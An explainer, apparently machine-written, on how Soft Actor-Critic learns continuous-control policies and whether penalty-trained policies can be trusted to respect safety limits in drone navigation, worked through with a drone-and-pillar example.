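# Soft Actor-Critic for continuous control, and whether its policies can be trusted in safety-constrained robot and drone navigation

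## Controlling a robot or drone, and what counts as a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and learns to favour the actions that scored well. Engineers use it to make legged robots walk and drones fly, often because nobody can design a good enough controller by hand. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for machines whose commands are continuous quantities, such as wheel speeds or rotor thrusts. Its distinguishing feature is that it rewards the controller for keeping its actions random as well as for doing the task. Whether the resulting controller can be trusted near things it must not hit is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some definitions.

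The running example is a palm-sized drone that has to cross a room to a goal, with a pillar in the way and a wall behind the goal. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a harder version of this task, with moving obstacles, and flew it on a Crazyflie, a small research quadcopter. The example's numbers come from their set-up, in which the controller issues a velocity command 100 times a second, the drone's onboard electronics track that command, and each practice flight in simulation lasts ten seconds.

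### States, actions, rewards and critics

The drone's *state* at each step consists of its position, its velocity and the position of the pillar. Its sensors usually measure only part of the state, called the *observation*. The *action* is the velocity command. After each action, the drone receives a *reward*, a number chosen by the designer, such as a small positive amount for each centimetre gained towards the goal and minus ten for touching the pillar. An *episode* is one flight, which ends at the goal, in a crash or at the time limit, so here it lasts at most 1,000 steps. The *policy*, also called the actor, is the function that turns the observation into an action or a probability distribution over actions. It is now almost always a neural network.

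Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much a future collision matters. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps a second, a crash one second away keeps about 37% of its weight in the sum, and a crash three seconds away about 5%. At ten steps a second with the same γ, those figures are 90% and 74%. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, makes the general point that the discount factor is part of the objective and has nothing to do with the sampling interval. Changing the control rate without changing γ therefore changes how much weight a distant crash has.

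The *critic*, or Q-function, is a second network. It estimates the return to be had from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It learns from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is an average over the randomness. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads. Each recorded step therefore corrects the critic slightly, and the effect of a crash at the pillar spreads backwards, step by step, to the states that came before it.

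If the drone had only a few possible actions, the critic would be enough, because the drone could score each action and take the best. But velocity commands vary continuously. Each dimension can be divided into a few values, but the number of combinations is the number of values raised to the power of the number of dimensions. *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) includes a simulated robot with six joints, where four torque values per joint already make 4,096 actions. For the drone, twenty values on each of three axes make 8,000 actions, and a learning step that uses 256 stored experiences would need some two million critic evaluations. The available speeds would still be coarse. Searching the continuous range directly means solving an optimisation problem at every step, which, as Lee notes, can itself be hard. Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training the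 policy network to output actions that the critic rates highly, following the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. In flight, the drone only has to evaluate the policy once for each command.

### Fresh data and old data

SAC is an *off-policy* method, which means it can learn from flights by earlier, worse versions of its policy as well as by the current one. It keeps these flights in a *replay buffer*, a large store from which it draws random samples. An *on-policy* method learns only from data that the current policy has just produced, and then discards that data.

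*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method that alternates between collecting a batch of fresh data and making several optimisation passes over it. PPO clips its objective so that changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in any one round brings no further gain in the objective.

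*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which learns from a replay buffer and outputs a single action for each state instead of a distribution over actions. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. It also updates the policy less often than the critics.

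Overestimating value affects safety as well as performance. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error can accumulate from step to step until arbitrarily bad states have high estimates. The replay buffer is another hazard, because a policy crashes less as it improves, so a buffer of limited size gradually loses its record of crashes. For this reason, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate, smaller buffer of failures and mix some of them into every training batch.

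For years, PPO was the default for training policies in simulation before moving them to a real robot, mainly because it scales easily across thousands of simulated copies. That is changing. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trains humanoid robot controllers with FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of the off-policy methods SAC and TD3 tuned for massively parallel simulation, and *FastDSAC* (2026) lists PPO, SAC and TD3 as common choices in robotics. The safety of SAC policies is therefore a practical question for robots being built now.

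### Three kinds of limit

The standard mathematical model for these problems is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a *cost*, a signal separate from the reward that records violations, and a limit on that cost. The task is then to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the limit. Subtracting a penalty from the reward, by contrast, lowers the return of some policies but doesn't exclude any.

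Researchers disagree on how to formulate a safety limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, and three kinds matter most for a drone. Suppose the designer wants the drone to stay at least 30 cm from the pillar, and let the cost c be 1 on any step when it is closer and 0 otherwise.

- A **per-step limit** requires c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 at every step t. No exceptions, on any flight.
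- A **chance limit** requires P( c(sₜ, aₜ) = 1 at any step t of the flight ) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.01, at most one flight in a hundred may enter the margin.
- A **cumulative-cost limit** requires E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d. The discounted number of steps inside the margin, averaged over flights, must stay below a budget d.

It is easy to build policies that pass one test and fail another. Here, δ is 1%, d is 3 steps, and there is no discounting, for simplicity.

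| Policy | Behaviour | Per-step limit | Chance limit | Cumulative-cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-cutter | inside the margin for 2 steps on every flight | broken | broken (100% of flights) | met (average 2) |
| Rare staller | clean on 199 flights in 200, then hovers beside the pillar for 800 steps | broken | met (0.5% of flights) | broken (average 4) |
| Wide berth | never enters the margin | met | met | met |

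The corner-cutter's row is the worrying one, because most constrained algorithms enforce a limit on cumulative cost, and a policy can stay within that limit while breaking the rule on every flight.

Two of the definitions coincide when the cost records only a crash and a crash ends the flight. The undiscounted cost of a flight is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of crashing. When violations can last longer, Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. A designer who wants the 1% chance limit can therefore meet it by setting a cumulative-cost budget of an average of 0.01 violating steps per flight. This budget is stricter than necessary, and it would rule out the rare staller, which meets the chance limit.

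Discounting weakens the guarantee, as Mestres and colleagues show for a cost of this kind with a budget spread over the flight. When γ is below 1, their bound on the violation probability is δ multiplied by a factor that grows with episode length. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the factor is about 2,300, so a nominal 1% limit guarantees nothing. Shrinking the budget by the same factor restores the guarantee but makes the constraint much more conservative. In their experiments, the direct chance formulation tended to stall learning, possibly because its sparse signal gives the algorithm little to learn from, so they trained on the discounted cumulative cost instead. It is common to train on an average cost in this way even when the goal is to limit a probability.

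Some authors, including Günster and colleagues, also use "chance limit" for a weaker constraint, a cap on the probability of violation at each separate step. At a violation probability of 0.1% per step, 63% of 1,000-step flights would include at least one violation if violations were independent. Real violations cluster in time, so the true figure would be lower, but the definition doesn't determine how much lower.

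Collision avoidance seems most naturally a per-step limit. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the leading example, since whether a car is touching something depends on its present state, not on an average over past trips. The surveys disagree about how hard such limits are to satisfy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls them significantly harder than cumulative ones, because the policy must stay inside the safe region whatever random events occur. Wachi and colleagues call them easier, in theory and in practice. Both are probably right about different things, since it is simple to check one proposed action against a known rule but hard to guarantee that no gust of wind will ever cause a violation. Günster and colleagues concede that nobody can enforce the hard version in a random environment, so they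 use probabilities instead.

### Clear of the wall and unable to stop

All three limits apply to the states the drone passes through, but checking them at a single instant doesn't show whether the drone can still avoid violating them later.

Suppose the drone overshoots the goal and heads straight for the wall at 3 m/s, and it can brake at no more than 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2u), where v is speed and u is deceleration, which gives 1.125 m. One metre from the wall, the drone has touched nothing, so its safety cost is still zero, but it will hit the wall at 1 m/s even under full braking. At half the speed, it would need only 28 cm to stop.

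A *safe* state is one that currently breaks no rule. A *recoverable* state is one from which some sequence of actions keeps the drone safe from then on. Every recoverable state is safe, but some safe states are not recoverable, and there are more of these at higher speeds. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) represents this difference by subtracting a correction from the distance to the obstacle. The correction is never negative and depends on the robot's dynamics. In the wall example, it is the braking distance, and the drone can no longer avoid the wall once the result drops below zero.

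Papers define safe states differently, so a report that a robot stayed in its safe set can mean different things. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call a state "viable" if some policy can avoid failure from it for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They use a finite horizon because their noise is unbounded, and no drone stays safe forever under unbounded noise. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses the term "viability kernel" with no time limit. Günster and colleagues call a state "feasible" if it stays safe under one particular policy, which is a narrower condition than requiring only that some policy could keep it safe.

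The distinction also matters for learning, because a cost signal triggered only by contact arrives after the actual mistake, which was flying that fast that close to an obstacle. The critic has to trace the cost back to that earlier decision, and it may not learn to do this accurately. Designers often add earlier penalties by hand. In a penalty-only version of their drone task, built for comparison, Mestres and colleagues penalised the drone for entering the margin around an obstacle and also for being on course to enter it within half a second. Control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a robot may use up its remaining safety margin, build the same foresight into a rule that a separate component can check.

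### During training and after it

A safety claim should specify whether it covers training or only the final policy. Safety during training means that every intermediate policy respects the limit, including the clumsy early ones. Zhao and colleagues classify methods by this distinction and place those that rely on soft penalties in the group that aims for safety only after training. With these methods, the policy may violate the limits while it learns and may have trouble becoming safe at all. According to *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), nobody can guarantee hard per-step safety during training without prior knowledge of the robot's dynamics. For example, a learner that knows nothing about braking has to find out what happens when it brakes late.

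Crashes in simulation do no damage, and most drone policies begin training there. But the final policy then flies in a world that differs from the simulated one. Mestres and colleagues randomly vary drag, thrust and command delays during training, so that the real drone resembles at least some of the simulated ones. Surveys usually describe safety "after convergence", which refers to the training environment. Safety in deployment needs separate evidence from hardware.

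### The question

The simplest way to train a drone to avoid the pillar is to penalise collisions. When Mestres and colleagues tested PPO with only a penalty, it got a higher return by being less safe, and larger penalties made training unstable. On a humanoid squatting task, the penalty approach did about as well as their constrained method when the penalty weight was well chosen, but they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. They were comparing their own method with a baseline, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made the drone safer. PPO also learns differently from SAC. Still, the result is consistent with Lee's general warning that randomness in a learned policy provides exploration but does not certify safety.

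*Plain SAC* will mean SAC trained in this way, with safety included only as a penalty in the reward. A high return is not enough to trust such a policy, because it combines progress and collisions into one number. A serious safety claim would have to specify the kind of limit, the rate of violation, and the starting states and speeds it covers, and it would have to hold on the real drone as well as in the simulator. The penalty does not explicitly require any of this, so support for such a claim must come from the mathematics of the penalty, the randomness that SAC rewards, or tests of the finished policy.

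## How Soft Actor-Critic learns a policy

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, January 2018) introduced SAC. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, December 2018) simplified the algorithm and made one hard-to-tune setting adjust automatically. This section follows the December version, which is the one in general use, except where the January paper differs in an instructive way. At every step of the algorithm, plain SAC treats the collision penalty the same way as the reward for progress.

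### Reward plus entropy

SAC adds its bonus for randomness to the reward at every step:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here π(·|s) is the policy's distribution over actions in state s, and H is the entropy of that distribution, the average of −log π(a|s) over actions drawn from it, with natural logarithms throughout. A command equally likely to fall anywhere in a window of width w has entropy log w. This is 0.69 for a window 2 units wide, 0 for a window 1 unit wide, and negative for anything narrower. Negative entropy is normal for continuous actions.

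The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. As α goes to zero, SAC's objective reduces to the ordinary one. Dividing the objective by α does not change which policy is best, so only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α. The effect of the drone's crash penalty of minus ten therefore depends on α. The January paper left α out and instead multiplied the reward by a hand-picked scale of 5, 10 or 20, depending on the simulated robot. When the scale was too small, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward, and when it was too large, the policy learned quickly but became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution.

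Haarnoja and colleagues wanted the entropy bonus to keep the policy exploring while it gives up on clearly bad options, and to spread its probability evenly across equally good actions. A drone that can pass the pillar on either side would ideally keep both routes open during training.

### The soft Bellman backup

Adding entropy to the objective changes the critic. The *soft Q-value* of an action counts future entropy as well as future reward, and it satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

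Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ], where V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ]

V(s) is the soft value of a state, an average over the actions the policy might take there. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Q includes entropy only from the next step onwards, because the action a is already fixed when Q is computed. The policy update includes the entropy of the current step.

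Soft value includes future entropy, so a state where many different actions work well has a higher soft value than one that requires a precise command. The policy can have more entropy in the open air beside the pillar than in a narrow gap between pillar and wall, so the drone mildly prefers open air even before any crash penalty is counted. The size of that preference depends on α, and nothing guarantees that it will be large enough to matter.

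### Moving the policy towards exp(Q/α)/Z

Suppose the critic is correct and the task is to choose the best action distribution p for one state. The quantity to maximise is the average of Q(s, a) − α log p(a). A few lines of algebra, set out in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), turn this into

α log Z − α KL( p ‖ exp(Q/α)/Z )

Z is the sum of exp(Q/α) over all actions (an integral when actions are continuous), and it makes the probabilities add up to one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The first term does not depend on p, so the best choice is p = exp(Q/α)/Z.

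Suppose the drone in front of the pillar has three possible moves, left, straight on and right, with soft Q-values of 2, 1 and 2. At α = 0.5, the formula gives probabilities of 47%, 6% and 47%. At α = 0.1, the probability of flying straight on falls to about 0.002%. In general, if two actions differ in soft Q-value by ΔQ, the better one is exp(ΔQ/α) times as likely as the other.

With continuous actions, Z is usually impossible to compute, and nobody can draw samples from exp(Q/α)/Z directly. SAC therefore restricts the policy to a convenient family of distributions Π, usually built from Gaussians, and picks the member closest to the ideal one:

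π_new = argmin over π′ in Π of KL( π′ ‖ exp(Q_old/α)/Z )

Z now drops out because it is the same for every candidate. The order of the two arguments in the KL divergence matters when a drone can pass the pillar on either side. This order heavily penalizes putting probability where exp(Q/α) is close to zero, but only lightly penalizes ignoring a region where it is high. When the ideal distribution has two well-separated peaks and the policy can form only one, it therefore tends to settle on a single peak. This helps the drone, since averaging left and right would steer it into the pillar. But *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* also notes that training can settle on the worse peak and stay there.

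### What soft policy iteration guarantees

Alternating the two steps, evaluating the policy with the soft backup and then improving it with the KL step, is called *soft policy iteration*. Both 2018 papers prove the same theorem about it. Starting from any policy in Π, the alternation converges to a policy π* with

Q^π*(s, a) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every policy π in Π, every state s and every action a,

provided that the set of actions is finite.

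The proof has three parts. In the evaluation step, adding the policy's entropy at the next state to the reward turns the problem into ordinary policy evaluation, in which every sweep of backups shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce the error to 1% of its original size. This step needs a finite action set to keep the entropy, and therefore the combined reward, bounded.

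In the improvement step, the old policy is itself one of the candidates, so the best candidate does at least as well against the old critic:

E over a from π_new of [ Q_old(s, a) − α log π_new(a|s) ] ≥ V_old(s)

Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation at each successive state never lowers the right-hand side, which converges to Q_new, so Q_old(s, a) ≤ Q_new(s, a) for every state and action. The Q-values therefore never fall from one round to the next, and because they are bounded above, they converge. At the limit, no policy in Π improves on the current one in any state, and the same repeated substitution shows that no policy in Π has a higher soft Q-value for any state and action.

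Neither assumption behind the theorem holds on a robot. The drone's velocity command can take infinitely many values, so its entropy has no lower bound. If the commands were also unbounded, the objective would have no upper bound, because the policy could increase its entropy without limit by spreading over ever larger speeds, as *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The theorem also requires an exact table with one entry for every state and action, and Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that they can run exact soft policy iteration only in that case.

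The proof requires the improvement step to succeed in every state at once, which is no longer guaranteed when a network replaces the table. States share the network's parameters, so a better fit in one state can mean a worse fit in another, and the states that occur most often in the replay buffer get the most weight. For the drone, states just in front of the pillar may be a small share of the buffer and so get little weight. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* describes the effects of this implicit weighting as not yet well understood. It also says that improving a policy against an estimated Q-function does not guarantee improvement against the true one.

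Later theory has relaxed the assumptions but still does not cover the algorithm used in practice. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that soft policy iteration converges quadratically once it is close to the optimum, so each round roughly squares the remaining error. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, but it assumes that a fixed set of features can represent the soft Q-function of the policies involved, up to an offset for each state. Like the Wasserstein paper, it analyses an idealised update in continuous time rather than the training of networks on small batches of replayed data.

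Even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, π* is optimal for reward plus entropy. The theorem includes no cost signal and no limit on one. If the reward includes a crash penalty, π* makes the optimal trade-off between progress, entropy and crashes under whatever weights the designer chose.

### From tables to networks

The practical algorithm replaces both steps with gradient updates on networks. It keeps two critics, a slowly changing copy of each, one policy network and the temperature. With the December paper's settings, it does one round of updates after each environment step, using a random batch of 256 transitions from a buffer of one million. At 100 commands a second, that buffer holds about 2.8 hours of the drone's flying, or a thousand full-length flights.

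Each stored transition records the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and a flag d that equals 1 if the flight ended there. Both critics learn by reducing the squared gap to a shared target y:

J_Q = E[ ½ ( Q(s, a) − y )² ]

y = r + γ (1 − d) ( min( Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′) ) − α log π(a′|s′) )

The action a′ is a fresh sample from the current policy. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* that this makes old data usable, because the stored transition supplies only what happened after action a, and the current policy is used only at the next state.

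Like TD3, SAC takes the lower of its two critics' estimates. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a 21-joint simulated humanoid with one critic, but two made learning much faster, especially on the harder tasks.

The bars on Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ mark the *target networks*, copies of the critics that follow them with a delay. Without the delay, each critic would be trained towards a target that changes whenever the critic does. After every round, each target parameter moves a fraction τ of the way towards the matching critic parameter. The default τ is 0.005, so a change in the critic takes a few hundred rounds to reach its target network. In the January paper's tests, a large τ sometimes made training unstable and a small one made it slow. Kleuker and colleagues got better results by copying the critics in full at intervals.

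The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mishandling terminal transitions, which the flag d marks, as one of three common bugs. When a drone's flight has ended, the target must be y = r, with no future value added. Otherwise, the target for a crash would include the value of flying on afterwards.

The policy update uses only the stored states. For each one, it draws a new action and reduces

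J_π = E[ α log π(a|s) − min( Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) ) ]

This objective is the KL step multiplied by α, with Z dropped. Its gradient depends on how the sampled action changes with the policy's parameters, which SAC computes using *reparameterisation*. The policy network outputs a centre μ and a spread σ, a random number ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and the action is a fixed function of all three. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, the critic's gradient with respect to the action can be backpropagated to μ and σ. The older alternative uses only the scores of sampled actions, which gives noisier gradients.

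SAC's critic can be trained in different ways. Kleuker and colleagues compared six alternative critics across about 27,000 training runs. Critics that learned from replayed sequences of many consecutive steps did better on continuous control than the standard critic, which looks one step ahead.

### The squashed Gaussian

A Gaussian can produce any number, but the drone's velocity command has limits. SAC therefore draws u = μ + σε and executes a = tanh(u), which lies between −1 and 1. The software then scales a to physical units. According to *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), this squashed Gaussian is the most common action distribution in continuous control.

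Squashing changes the probability density, so the formula for log π needs a correction for each action dimension:

log π(a|s) = Σᵢ [ log N(uᵢ; μᵢ, σᵢ) − log( 1 − tanh²(uᵢ) ) ]

Here N is the Gaussian density. Near zero, tanh hardly changes distances, so the correction is negligible. At u = 2, tanh compresses a small interval by a factor of about 14, which raises the probability density by the same factor. Without the correction, a policy could be rewarded for high entropy while sending almost every command to the limit.

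As a result, entropy depends on μ as well as σ, as *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) points out in a study of exploration. A policy centred near full speed has lower entropy, so the entropy bonus pulls μ back towards zero.

### Temperature as a multiplier

The January paper's reward scale had to be tuned for each robot. No single value can be right for long, because the size of the rewards changes as the policy improves. In December, Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the setting with a constraint. They ask for the policy with the highest expected return whose average entropy is at least a target H̄ at every time step:

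maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H̄ for all t

Consider the last step of an episode, where no future complicates matters. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to introduce a multiplier α ≥ 0 and write

max over π, min over α ≥ 0, of E[ r ] + α ( E[ −log π(a|s) ] − H̄ )

If the policy's entropy is below H̄, the bracket is negative, and the minimisation over α can make the whole expression arbitrarily low. If the entropy is above H̄, the minimum is at α = 0. The maximising policy therefore satisfies the constraint. Because the problem is convex, the max and the min can be swapped. With α held fixed, the inner maximisation is then over reward plus α times entropy, which is SAC's objective. The temperature α is the Lagrange multiplier of the entropy constraint. Working backwards from the last step extends the argument to the whole episode, with a separate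 α for each step, and the practical algorithm merges these into one.

What remains is a loss for α:

J(α) = E[ −α log π(a|s) − α H̄ ]

SAC adjusts the temperature α by gradient descent on a loss whose slope is the current average entropy minus the target. α therefore falls when the policy is more random than required, giving reward more weight, and rises when the policy is too deterministic. In principle the policy should be fully optimised before each change of α, but SAC takes one small step on each in turn. The convergence proof for such truncated schemes requires convexity, which neural networks lack, though Haarnoja and colleagues report that the method works in practice. Zhan and colleagues object that every change in α also shifts the critics' targets, which adds noise to the value estimates. They avoid this by learning separate critics for reward and entropy.

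The entropy constraint limits how deterministic the policy may become. It is unrelated to safety and doesn't account for obstacles such as the pillar. Lagrangian SAC uses the same mathematics to add a second multiplier that penalizes collisions, but plain SAC has only the entropy multiplier.

The entropy constraint also applies to an average over states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this so that the policy could explore where the best action is uncertain and be precise where it is clear. Suppose a drone has one command and an entropy target of −1, and spends a tenth of its time close to a pillar. It could meet the target by choosing commands from a window 0.52 wide in the open and 0.018 wide beside the pillar, or from a window 0.31 wide in the open and completely at random beside the pillar. The policy becomes precise beside the pillar only if the critic has learned that Q drops steeply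 towards it, which makes exp(Q/α) narrow. In the implementation of Kleuker and colleagues, the average runs over states drawn from the replay buffer, so it includes places that only earlier policies visited.

Zhan and colleagues overstate what the equation requires when they describe the mechanism as one uniform entropy target for all states, although it does use a single α for every state. Their alternative gives the policy an entropy budget for the whole trajectory. They set that budget much lower for two simulated robots, a humanoid and a two-legged walker, than for the others, because overly random actions made these two especially prone to falling.

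### Why the default target is −dim(A)

The usual entropy target is H̄ = −dim(A), minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 for a single command and −3 for the drone's three velocity axes. A one-dimensional uniform distribution of width w has entropy log w, so an entropy of −1 corresponds to w = 1/e ≈ 0.37, or about 18% of a range from −1 to 1. A Gaussian well away from the limits has the same entropy when its standard deviation is about 0.09. The drone's commands on each axis therefore vary within a band roughly 0.37 m/s wide if full scale is 1 m/s, or 1.1 m/s wide if full scale is 3 m/s.

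The default target entropy is a heuristic, and other papers have changed it. *FlashSAC* (2026) sets the target from a fixed standard deviation of 0.15. *FastDSAC* uses a target of 0 because the default made some runs on a 61-joint humanoid settle too early on poor behaviour. Kleuker and colleagues start at the default and tighten the target during training.

| Source | Target entropy per action dimension | Equivalent uniform window on [−1, 1] |
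|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues, default | −1 | 0.37 |
| Kleuker and colleagues, end of training | −1.9 | 0.15 |
| *FlashSAC* | −0.48 | 0.62 |
| *FastDSAC* | 0 | 1.00 |
| Highest possible | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The default entropy target also ignores the range of the actions. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, argue that changing the units of the actions should not change the best policy, but that it does when the entropy target is fixed. Suppose an engineer limits an indoor drone to 0.1 m/s and lets the policy work directly in metres per second. The highest possible entropy is then log 0.2, or about −1.6 per axis, which is below the target of −1. Because the policy can never reach the target, α grows without limit, and the entropy term eventually outweighs the reward, including the crash penalty. Computing entropy on commands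 scaled to [−1, 1] avoids the problem.

A negative entropy target can also undermine a crash penalty. When the policy's entropy is at the target, the entropy bonus is negative on average. With three axes, a target of −3 and α = 0.05, it lowers the soft value by 0.15 per step, which adds up to about 15 over a long flight at γ = 0.99. A crash brings a penalty of 10 but ends these reductions, because the flag d removes all future terms. If the flight ahead offers little reward, the soft critic can then assign a higher value to an early crash than to flying on. Whether this happens depends on the reward and on where α settles, so it is worth checking.

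### One transition through every update

Suppose a drone has a single command, its sideways velocity, where +1 means full speed to the right. The drone is 60 cm in front of a pillar and slightly to the right of its centre. The replay buffer holds one step from this position, with an action of 0.4 and a reward of 0.1, after which the flight continued. The discount factor γ is 0.99, the temperature α starts at 0.2, and the target entropy H̄ is −1. The step size is 0.1 for the critics and the policy and 0.01 for the temperature. These are far larger than in real training, to make the changes visible. For simplicity, each network output is updated directly, as if it were an independent parameter.

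The critics come first. At the next state, the policy outputs μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, and the random draw is ε = 0.5. This gives u′ = 0.7 and a′ = tanh(0.7) = 0.604. The Gaussian log-density is −0.128 and the tanh correction adds 0.455, so log π = 0.327. The target networks value this action at 2.8 and 2.5, and the algorithm takes 2.5:

y = 0.1 + 0.99 × (2.5 − 0.2 × 0.327) = 2.51

The two critics currently estimate the stored action's value as 2.9 and 2.4. Each estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 2.51, to 2.861 and 2.411.

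If the drone had hit the pillar on that step, the reward would have been −10 and the termination flag would have removed the future-value term, so y would also have been −10. The critics' estimates would have dropped to 1.61 and 1.16, still positive even with this exaggerated step size. A critic needs many samples of a crash before its estimate matches the penalty, which is one reason rare crashes are hard to learn from.

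The policy update samples a new action instead of using the stored action of 0.4. Suppose the policy outputs μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5 at this state, and the noise sample is ε = 0.4. Then u = 0.5, a = 0.462 and log π = −0.066. The lower of the two critics rises by 0.6 per unit of a here, since moving further right clears the pillar sooner. Through the tanh, this gives a gradient of 0.6 × 0.786 = 0.472 that pushes μ up. The entropy term pushes μ back towards zero with a gradient of 0.2 × 0.924 = 0.185. Together they move μ from 0.300 to 0.329. Both terms also increase σ, from 0.500 to 0.551, because entropy favours more spread and the sampled action was above the mean, where the critic's value is higher.

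The same draw gives an entropy estimate of 0.066, against a target of −1. The policy is much more random than required, so the temperature α falls from 0.200 to 0.189, and reward will count slightly more in the next update.

The last step updates the target networks. If the first target network's estimate for the stored action was 2.8, it now moves 0.5% of the way towards 2.861, to 2.8003. In real training, each of these steps averages over 256 transitions, and the cycle repeats hundreds of thousands of times.

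### The mean action

During training, the drone samples its commands from the policy. After training, it usually drops the noise and executes the mean action, tanh(μ). Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC this way and found that it usually scored higher than sampling. They also cautioned that the mean action does not, in general, maximise return, because the policy was trained to maximise return and entropy together.

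The mean action, tanh(μ), differs from both the average and the most probable sampled command. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the mean action is 0.46, the average command is 0.39, and the most probable command is 0.69. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) attributes a loss of performance on simulated humanoids to this distortion by the tanh function, and reports better results after correcting for it.

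The difference between the sampled policy and its mean action can be larger. Suppose the drone flies exactly at the centre of the pillar, where left and right are equally good, and the policy outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1. The squashed distribution then has two peaks, near −0.96 and +0.96, but the mean action is 0, straight ahead. In training, random draws soon push the drone off the centre line, and the policy can then commit to one side. With the noise switched off, nothing moves the drone off that line. A tie this exact is unlikely in a real room, but it shows that the critics and the training record apply to the sampled policy, while the drone follows the mean action after training. Its crash rate may therefore be higher or lower than the one measured during training.

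### The 2018 benchmarks

Both 2018 papers tested SAC on simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and two humanoids, with between 3 and 21 action dimensions. They compared it with PPO, TD3, soft Q-learning (an earlier maximum-entropy method) and DDPG, the deterministic off-policy method that TD3 improves on. Each algorithm trained with five random seeds and ran one test episode every 1,000 steps. SAC roughly matched the others on the easier robots and clearly beat them on the harder ones, in both learning speed and final return. DDPG made no progress on the ant or the humanoids. When Haarnoja and colleagues removed the entropy term and made the policy deterministic, results on the 21-joint humanoid varied far more between seeds. In the December paper, automatic temperature adjustment worked well on every task, and SAC was also trained on two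 real robots.

Newer comparisons broadly agree, with exceptions. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, SAC reached a return of 9,336 on the humanoid, against 6,869 for PPO and 5,632 for TD3, but on the one-legged hopper it scored 2,483 and TD3 scored 3,569. Kleuker and colleagues measured how much performance an algorithm loses when it must use the same settings on all seven continuous tasks. SAC lost 17.5% of its best score and PPO lost 37.9%, although the search centred on settings tuned for SAC, which may have favoured it. All these figures are based on returns. The benchmark tasks have no pillars to avoid, and none of the comparisons counted how often a policy violated a limit.

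## Theory: what a reward penalty implies about collisions

Under a few simplifying assumptions, we can use plain SAC's objective to calculate how often the best possible policy would collide, even without tests.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose a shortcut close to the pillar earns the drone 2 more units of reward than the long way round, and a collision subtracts 100, including any reward lost because the flight ends. Ignoring entropy for now, if the shortcut ends in a collision with probability p, its expected reward exceeds the detour's by 2 − 100p. The policy that maximizes the designer's reward therefore takes the shortcut whenever p is below 2%.

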